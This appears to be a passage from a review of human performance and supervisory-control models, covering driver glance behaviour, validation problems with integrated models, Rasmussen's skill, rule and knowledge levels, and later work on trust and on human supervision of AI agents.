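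As a simplified example, suppose another half-second at the screen is worth 0.3 points but raises the chance of spending a tenth of a second off the road by 4 percentage points. If the penalty for this is 5 points, the expected loss is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 points, so the driver keeps looking. If the following half-second adds 8 percentage points of risk, the expected loss is 0.4 points and the driver looks up. If lane-centring assistance, which steers the car towards the middle of its lane, halved both risks, the expected losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 points, and the driver would keep looking for the whole second. The researchers treat this learned tolerance of uncertainty as a form of trust in the automation.

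The model was first fitted to data from a driving simulator, with two speeds, two screen layouts, and searches with or without a target. The fit adjusted four sources of noise and the weight given to driving. The model accounted for 89 per cent of the variance in the average length of a glance at the screen, but only 53 per cent of the variance in how far the car strayed sideways.

They then compared the model, without changing those settings, with natural driving in more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles. The data covered a year and included 27,676 sequences of touchscreen use from 7,511 trips. In both the model and the data, glances at the screen were shorter at higher speeds and longer with lane centring on. The model accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in average glance length across three speed bands, with and without lane centring.

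This is stronger evidence than another fit to the simulator data would have been. But the 97 per cent comes from only six averages, and any model that got both trends in the right direction would probably correlate fairly well with them. Jokinen and colleagues report a root-mean-square error of 1.7 without giving a unit, so the size of a typical error is hard to judge. The simulated glances were too long with lane centring and too short without it, so the model exaggerated the effect of the assistance.

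The comparison also did not isolate the effect of lane centring. When lane centring was on, adaptive cruise control also managed the car's speed, which could have led drivers to look away for longer. The simulated road had no other traffic or pedestrians. The model can therefore help designers compare screens or kinds of assistance, but it cannot predict whether a driver who looks away will notice a hazard in time.

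### Why valid parts may not make a valid whole

Even if every part of a model has passed its own test, the parts may not work together correctly. The 1990 review, edited by Baron, who also led the work on PROCRU, states this problem in its chapter on modelling. The chapter found no fully validated example on any of the four routes.

Researchers usually test scanning models on people who are only watching, and diagnosis models on people who are only diagnosing. Joining the two models requires an assumption about how often someone looks at pump D while investigating pump B, which neither test measures. If the modeller keeps the glance rate from the scanning experiment, the simulated operator will notice trouble at D sooner than a real one would.

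Small errors can also build up. If four parts of a simulation each overestimate their quantity by 10 per cent, and the simulation multiplies the four quantities together, the result is 46 per cent too high, because 1.1⁴ is about 1.46. Errors in opposite directions can cancel and make the simulation look more accurate than its parts.

A good fit to the overall result is weak evidence for a model if the modeller can adjust many constants. Suppose operators take 90 seconds on average to detect a failure. One model assumes that they look every 10 seconds and need nine readings, while another assumes that they look every 15 seconds and need six. Both fit the average exactly, but if a new display lets operators look every 5 seconds, the first predicts detection in 45 seconds and the second in 30. A designer cannot tell from the original fit which prediction to believe.

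A record of eye movements would immediately distinguish the two models. Kok and Vanwijk's proposal to fit several measures of behaviour is useful for the same reason. Another safeguard is to test the fitted constants in a new setting, as in the driving study. Both safeguards become harder to apply as a model grows, because a fuller simulation needs more constants and more kinds of data.

### The case for using them anyway

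Modellers reply that a simulation can expose a bad design without predicting every action accurately. Harris, Iavecchia and Dick (1989), in *The Human Operator Simulator (HOS-IV)*, argue that evaluation should ideally happen early, while the system is still cheap to change. A rough warning at that stage may be more useful than an accurate measurement of a finished cockpit.

The best example in the 1990 review is a simulation of a sensor operator's work on the US Navy's P-3C patrol aircraft. The Navy wanted the operator, who already handled electronic countermeasures, to use an infrared sensor as well. In 1979 Lane and colleagues used HOS to simulate three versions of the aircraft: one without infrared equipment, a prototype with the equipment added separately, and a proposed update in which it was better integrated and more automated. *Applications* reports that the simulation predicted the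 prototype's operator would do the normal work less well and rarely finish the infrared tasks. The same problems had already appeared in the fleet. In the simulation of the update, the operator completed all the infrared tasks and did the normal work better than before.

HOS reproduced a serious overload that people had seen in real aircraft, and its results suggested a remedy. The result for the update was a forecast, but the match with the prototype was not, because the fleet's problems were already known. A designer could reasonably have used the forecast to decide what to test next in a simulator with real operators.

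HOS is difficult to use early in the design of a new system because much of the information it needs does not exist yet. It requires the type and position of each display and control, as well as written procedures for the operator and the equipment. *Approaches to Human Performance Modeling* recommends assembling a team of engineers and human factors specialists to decide these details quickly. Writing the procedures may reveal gaps in the design before anyone runs the program, but it takes time, and the simulation's results depend on the team's guesses.

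Not all aircraft makers found the effort worthwhile. In 1978 three companies reported using computer models to estimate crew workload. When the review's contributors contacted them again, two had moved to newer models and the third had not used its own for several years. None of the six other manufacturers they contacted reported using workload models. Those six apparently relied on human factors specialists, hand-drawn timelines, and simulator trials with people.

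## Why researchers judge single models inadequate

In February 1983, nine specialists met for two days in Sarasota, Florida, and concluded that no available model could describe supervision as a whole, although PROCRU and HOS already existed. Sheridan chaired the meeting. The other participants were Renwick Curry of NASA, Baruch Fischhoff of Decision Research, Neville Moray of the University of Toronto, Richard Pew of Bolt Beranek and Newman, Jens Rasmussen of Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, William Rouse of the Georgia Institute of Technology, Henk Stassen of Delft University of Technology and David Woods of Westinghouse.

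Sheridan and Hennessy report three conclusions from the participants' review of published models:

- For starting and stopping, tuning a running process and managing faults, researchers had developed only separate, qualitative models.
- Every model described particular functions, such as monitoring, planning, learning or intervening.
- Nobody had applied any model to more than one mode, and none described how the functions work together.

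The participants found the results of a decade's work "not very promising" for anyone who wanted concise, predictive models. They still thought the research worth continuing, because they were learning from it to see supervision as a combination of activities rather than one elementary kind of behaviour.

This conclusion was expert judgement rather than the result of a systematic comparison. The participants met to discuss how to run experiments on supervision and what designers need from researchers. Each wrote a short paper beforehand, and the report merges those papers with the discussion. It does not list the models reviewed or compare their predictions. But Curry, Rouse and Sheridan had built models of failure detection, queueing and sampling, so they knew the limits of such models and had little reason to exaggerate them.

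Taken literally, the conclusions were slightly too harsh. The models of Senders, Carbonell and Gai were quantitative, and Carbonell's team had tested theirs on both level flight and landing approaches, although they used new constants for each. PROCRU combined monitoring, steering and procedures, but only for a landing. The phrase "process tuning" suggests that the participants were thinking mainly of industrial plants, which their conclusions fit better.

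### Which parts of the work the models cover

The table sorts the families of models, including those developed since 1983, by the function they describe and the mode in which researchers have used them. A family gets an entry for a function and mode even if nobody has tested it thoroughly there. The table counts landings as stopping because Sheridan and Hennessy recommend flight simulators for studying starting and stopping. It counts repairs as intervening, following the workshop's definitions.

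| Function | Starting and stopping | Normal running | Managing faults | Out of operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | None | Satisficing | None | None |
| Instruct | Integrated simulation | Fan-out | None | None |
| Monitor | Scanning, integrated simulation | Sampling, scanning, Kalman filter | Failure detection | None |
| Intervene | None | Reliance, satisficing | Alarm response, reliance, queueing, diagnosis | Diagnosis |
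| Learn | None | Trust | Trust | None |

Nine of the 20 cells are empty, including the one for planning how to start and stop, where planning matters most. Roseborough's ship task came closest to filling that cell, but Sheridan reported no results for the task.

Some other entries cover only a small part of their cell. Fan-out accounts for the time an operator takes to instruct a robot, but not for whether the instructions are right. Trust models describe how operators learn what the automation can do, but not how they learn to plan better.

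### Four arguments against a complete model

The first obstacle is that nobody fully understands a real process, which makes the operator hard to model when something unexpected happens.

Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, distinguish familiar events, rare events that designers have prepared for, and events that nobody foresaw. They describe reviews of 29 serious cases in the nuclear industry and 100 air accidents, which found that the errors that caused accidents arose when operators faced unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated, or could not have. A simulation that contains only known faults therefore leaves out some of the most dangerous situations.

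Operators can notice a fault that nobody has listed in advance. Vicente and Rasmussen point out that a working system obeys certain constraints and that a fault breaks at least one of them. For example, if a pump delivers 40 litres a second and a meter further along the pipe shows 34, something is wrong, whatever the cause. A model could use this rule to predict that an operator will notice the problem, but not what the operator will think caused it. Incomplete knowledge of the process therefore hinders models of diagnosis more than models of detection.

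People's goals are also numerous and vague, but a model may not need exact weights for them. In the earlier choice between two pump settings, 5.2 bar beats 4.8 whenever service counts more than 1.33 times as much as economy. If everyone at the waterworks would weight service 1.5 to 3 times as heavily as economy, the model predicts 5.2 bar. If their weights range from 1 to 1.5, it makes no definite prediction, because some fall below 1.33 and others above it.

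Organisations can make goals less vague. Sheridan and Hennessy recommend an explicit policy on, for example, whether an operator should do a job by hand to stay in practice or leave it to the automation for efficiency. They also note that some operators favour speed and others accuracy, which a modeller can represent by giving each person different weights. Vague goals are therefore a better argument against using one set of constants for everyone than against using one kind of model. However, adjusting the weights doesn't help when people replace the goals altogether, as one of Charny's participants did.

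A third difficulty is that the operator's functions affect one another. Suppose a controller makes ten brief errors a week, and the operator looks at its gauge often enough to see five of them. If the operator comes to trust the controller more and looks half as often, they will see only two or three errors and may conclude that the controller has improved. A scanning model with fixed glance rates cannot predict this, and neither can a trust model in which the operator sees every error.

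Modellers who know the workload of two separate tasks typically still have to collect new ratings for doing both at once, according to Wang and Pinto's *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023). Some models calculate the combined load by treating sight, hearing and other capacities as separate resources, but researchers have not tested these methods extensively. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) reports an experiment that measures situational awareness and workload together. Studies of one type of vehicle have linked the two, but it is not known whether that link holds across different types.

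*Approaches to Human Performance Modeling* favors an overall model for design because other mental processes and the surroundings can change a limited model's results in uncertain ways. But these interactions also make an overall model laborious to test. Five functions form ten pairs, so studying every pair in all four modes would take 40 studies.

Even one such study can take a lot of work. Sheridan and Hennessy cite an investigation of nuclear plant failures in which analysing the decisions took nearly 120 hours per event, and only four major events were available. Experiments require less investigation, but their participants need more training. Stassen estimated that people typically need at least 100 to 400 hours of experience to develop realistic control strategies.

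Finally, the operator must be free to set new subgoals, so Sheridan and Hennessy conclude that a supervisory system can never be completely closed. Suppose two pumps fail together and the operator asks a brewery to stop drawing water for an hour. A simulation limited to the pumps and their written procedures could not produce that response. Even in a realistic training simulator, the experimenter sets only the starting conditions and later events. The operator's actions determine the rest, so no two runs are exactly alike.

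Despite this freedom, some of what the operator does is predictable. If the operator cannot see the gauges from the telephone, a five-minute call leaves them unread for five minutes, whatever the reason for the call. Existing models can estimate what the operator might miss in that time, so they can predict some consequences of a new subgoal even if they cannot predict that the operator will adopt it.

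### Skills, rules and knowledge

In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), Rasmussen explains why some of the operator's work is easier to model than the rest. He describes three levels of behaviour and illustrates them with a flowmeter.

Skill-based behaviour is smooth and needs no conscious attention. For example, an operator adjusting a valve to keep the flow at its target follows the meter's needle continuously and usually cannot explain how. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored procedure that the operator can usually state, such as recalibrating the meter if it still shows a flow when the valve is closed.

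If the meter still shows a flow after recalibration, the operator has no rules left to apply and needs knowledge-based behaviour, reasoning from an internal model of how the plant works. This reasoning might suggest a leak. The operator may look at the same dial at the skill, rule and knowledge levels but use it differently at each. The boundary between skills and rules is not sharp, and depends on the person's training and attention.

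Rasmussen illustrates the difficulty of moving from rules to reasoning with testimony from operators at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear power station where an accident occurred in 1979. One had interpreted a gauge according to an emergency procedure, which assumed a fault the designers had anticipated. Another said the operators were still trying to work out which procedure fit what was happening, although "It has not been written".

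According to Sheridan and Hennessy, researchers in 1983 could model skill-based and rule-based behaviour but not knowledge-based behaviour. Highly trained people have adapted to their task, so a modeller who can describe the task can predict much of what they do, as the optimal control model did for tracking. A modeller can also write rules into a program. But in an unfamiliar situation, people's actions depend on their own knowledge, experience and preferences.

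Later models have narrowed this gap. Cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar are general programs for simulating human thought. Wang and Pinto explain that such programs combine stored rules with a problem, which consists of a starting state, a goal, possible actions and a search strategy. A simulated operator can therefore find a sequence of actions that nobody wrote down as a procedure. This is a form of the planning that Rasmussen had in mind, so the claim that researchers can model only skills and rules is out of date. But the modeller still supplies the possible actions, so the simulated operator cannot telephone the brewery unless the modeller has included that action.

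Learning models have a similar limit. Jokinen and colleagues let their simulated driver learn when to look at the road instead of writing rules for it, but they still chose its tasks and rewards.

Researchers have also tried to model what people know and believe. Wang and Pinto describe two studies of the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. One reproduced an official finding that, just before the crash, the pilots did not believe any of the signals on the cockpit display. The other represented a pilot who does not know the aircraft's state and does not realize this. Both studies reconstruct an accident whose outcome was already known, which is easier than predicting what a crew will believe.

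The standard logic for such models also assumes that people know everything that follows from what they know. Under this assumption, an operator who knew that the valve was closed, that the meter was accurate and that it still showed a flow would immediately know that water was getting through. Real operators may take time to draw that conclusion, or never draw it. Researchers have proposed several changes to the logic to allow for this.

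A program that solves problems better is not necessarily a better model of an operator. Rasmussen argues that successful performance does not validate a model, and that researchers need to test its limits and errors. A program that diagnoses every fault correctly might be an excellent adviser, but it would fail to predict the operator's mistakes, which are what a designer most needs to know about.

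### Is a general model worth having?

Although Rasmussen took part in the workshop, he wanted a set of models, each reliable for a defined kind of work, and a qualitative framework to show where each applied. He did not think designers needed one quantitative model of the whole operator. At the waterworks, a designer could use the three levels to decide to display flows as well as pressures, so that operators can reason about leaks. The designer could then use the sampling model to help lay out the gauges.

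Rasmussen's proposal works only if the designer knows when each model stops being valid, as the sampling model does when demand rises in the morning. Rasmussen also recognised a weakness in the proposal, which is that quantitative models are least available for unfamiliar situations, where designers have few alternatives. This is because the models work best for behaviour based on skills and rules, which is also the easiest to test directly in experiments.

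Even so, Sebok and Wickens (2013) argue that models of pilots can narrow the range of questions researchers need to test in expensive simulator trials. With validated models, researchers may be able to answer some design questions without any trials.

*Cognitive Architectures* recounts a proposal by Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology, that researchers move from studying separate phenomena to building complete models of intelligent behaviour, and test them on the same range of tasks that people handle. This can be a demanding test. If a modeller sets the strength of the simulated operator's memory to fit one task and must keep it for the next ten, it is hard to fit all eleven well by adjustment alone.

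A general model can also cover so many possibilities that its predictions are too vague to be useful. Suppose an operator takes 2 seconds to correct a fault by habit, 30 seconds by following a procedure and 10 minutes by working out what is wrong. A model that includes all three methods but doesn't specify which one the operator will use predicts only that the correction will take between 2 seconds and 10 minutes. A limited model that predicts 30 seconds for operators following a procedure is more useful because an experiment could easily prove it wrong.

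Wang and Pinto describe two models of why pilots take a wrong turn on the ground. In the first, built with the simulation program D-OMAR, several intentions compete unconsciously in the pilot's mind and the pilot acts on the wrong one. In the second, built with ACT-R, errors emerge from complex interactions between the pilot, the co-pilot, the air traffic controller and the airport. A designer who believed the first explanation might try to make the correct turn stand out more, while one who believed the second might change how the crew and controller communicate. A record of the wrong turns alone may not show which explanation is right.

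### The judgement since 1983

Later reviews have generally favoured linking models over replacing them with a single one. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998), a review of models for military simulations, advised against settling on a single architecture and recommended modular structures that would make it easier for different models to work together.

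Validation has remained difficult. In *NASA's Use of Human Performance Models for NextGen Concept Development and Evaluations*, Gore, Hooey and Foyle (2011) say that integrated models are hard to validate partly because they are integrated. In *Predicting Pilot Error in NextGen*, Wickens, Sebok and colleagues reviewed 25 articles on models of pilot error, paying particular attention to how well researchers had validated them. They found five general classes of model on this topic alone.

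By 2023 there were many more general models, but Wang and Pinto still found none that met their needs. They work in aerospace and wanted models that could help verify the safety of aircraft shared between people and increasingly independent machines. They conclude that cognitive architectures take a lot of effort to build, tend to be brittle and are unsuitable for systematic verification. Simpler models based on random processes are easier to build, but they transfer poorly to new tasks and may not scale to industrial systems.

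Knowledge and belief were the least developed areas. In Wang and Pinto's comparison, none of the simulation models could represent them. Engineers use formal models to prove that a system is safe in every situation the model covers. Three of the twelve entries for formal models could represent knowledge and belief, but the only one of the twelve that could handle probabilities was not among those three.

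Such proofs quickly become harder as beliefs are added to the model. Suppose each of the four pumps can be in one of five conditions, giving 625 combinations. If the model also includes what the operator believes about each pump, there are 390,625 combinations. If it also includes what the computer believes the operator believes, there are about 244 million.

Wang and Pinto call for a unified framework, which need not be a single model of the mind. They recommend describing what people can do without specifying every mental mechanism, and building large models from smaller parts. Some programs already combine different approaches. In one simulation of landings, the task network program IMPRINT handled the order of the tasks, while ACT-R predicted how the pilot would perform each one.

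New quantitative models still tend to cover only one function. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, used data from 51 people to model how a supervisor's trust changes. Their model allows trust to respond differently to good and bad performance, and accounts for intermittent communication between the supervisor and the machine. This is more realistic than assuming that trust rises and falls at the same rate, but the model does not predict where the supervisor looks or what they plan.

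The qualitative description of supervision has spread further than any of the formulas. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) uses Sheridan's five functions, with "teach" in place of "instruct", as the starting point for studying how software developers supervise AI coding agents. The list helps researchers decide what to observe but does not predict how long a developer will take to notice an error.

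*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) gives a practical reason to combine models even without a complete theory. In its account, a supervisor needs a usable mental model, awareness of the situation, the authority to intervene and enough time, all at once. People who have only been monitoring a system also need time to work out its state before they act. Suppose harm will follow 60 seconds after a failure, and separate models predict that a person will take 25 seconds to notice the failure, 25 to understand it and 15 to respond. Each time looks acceptable alone, but they total 65 seconds, so the response comes 5 seconds too late.
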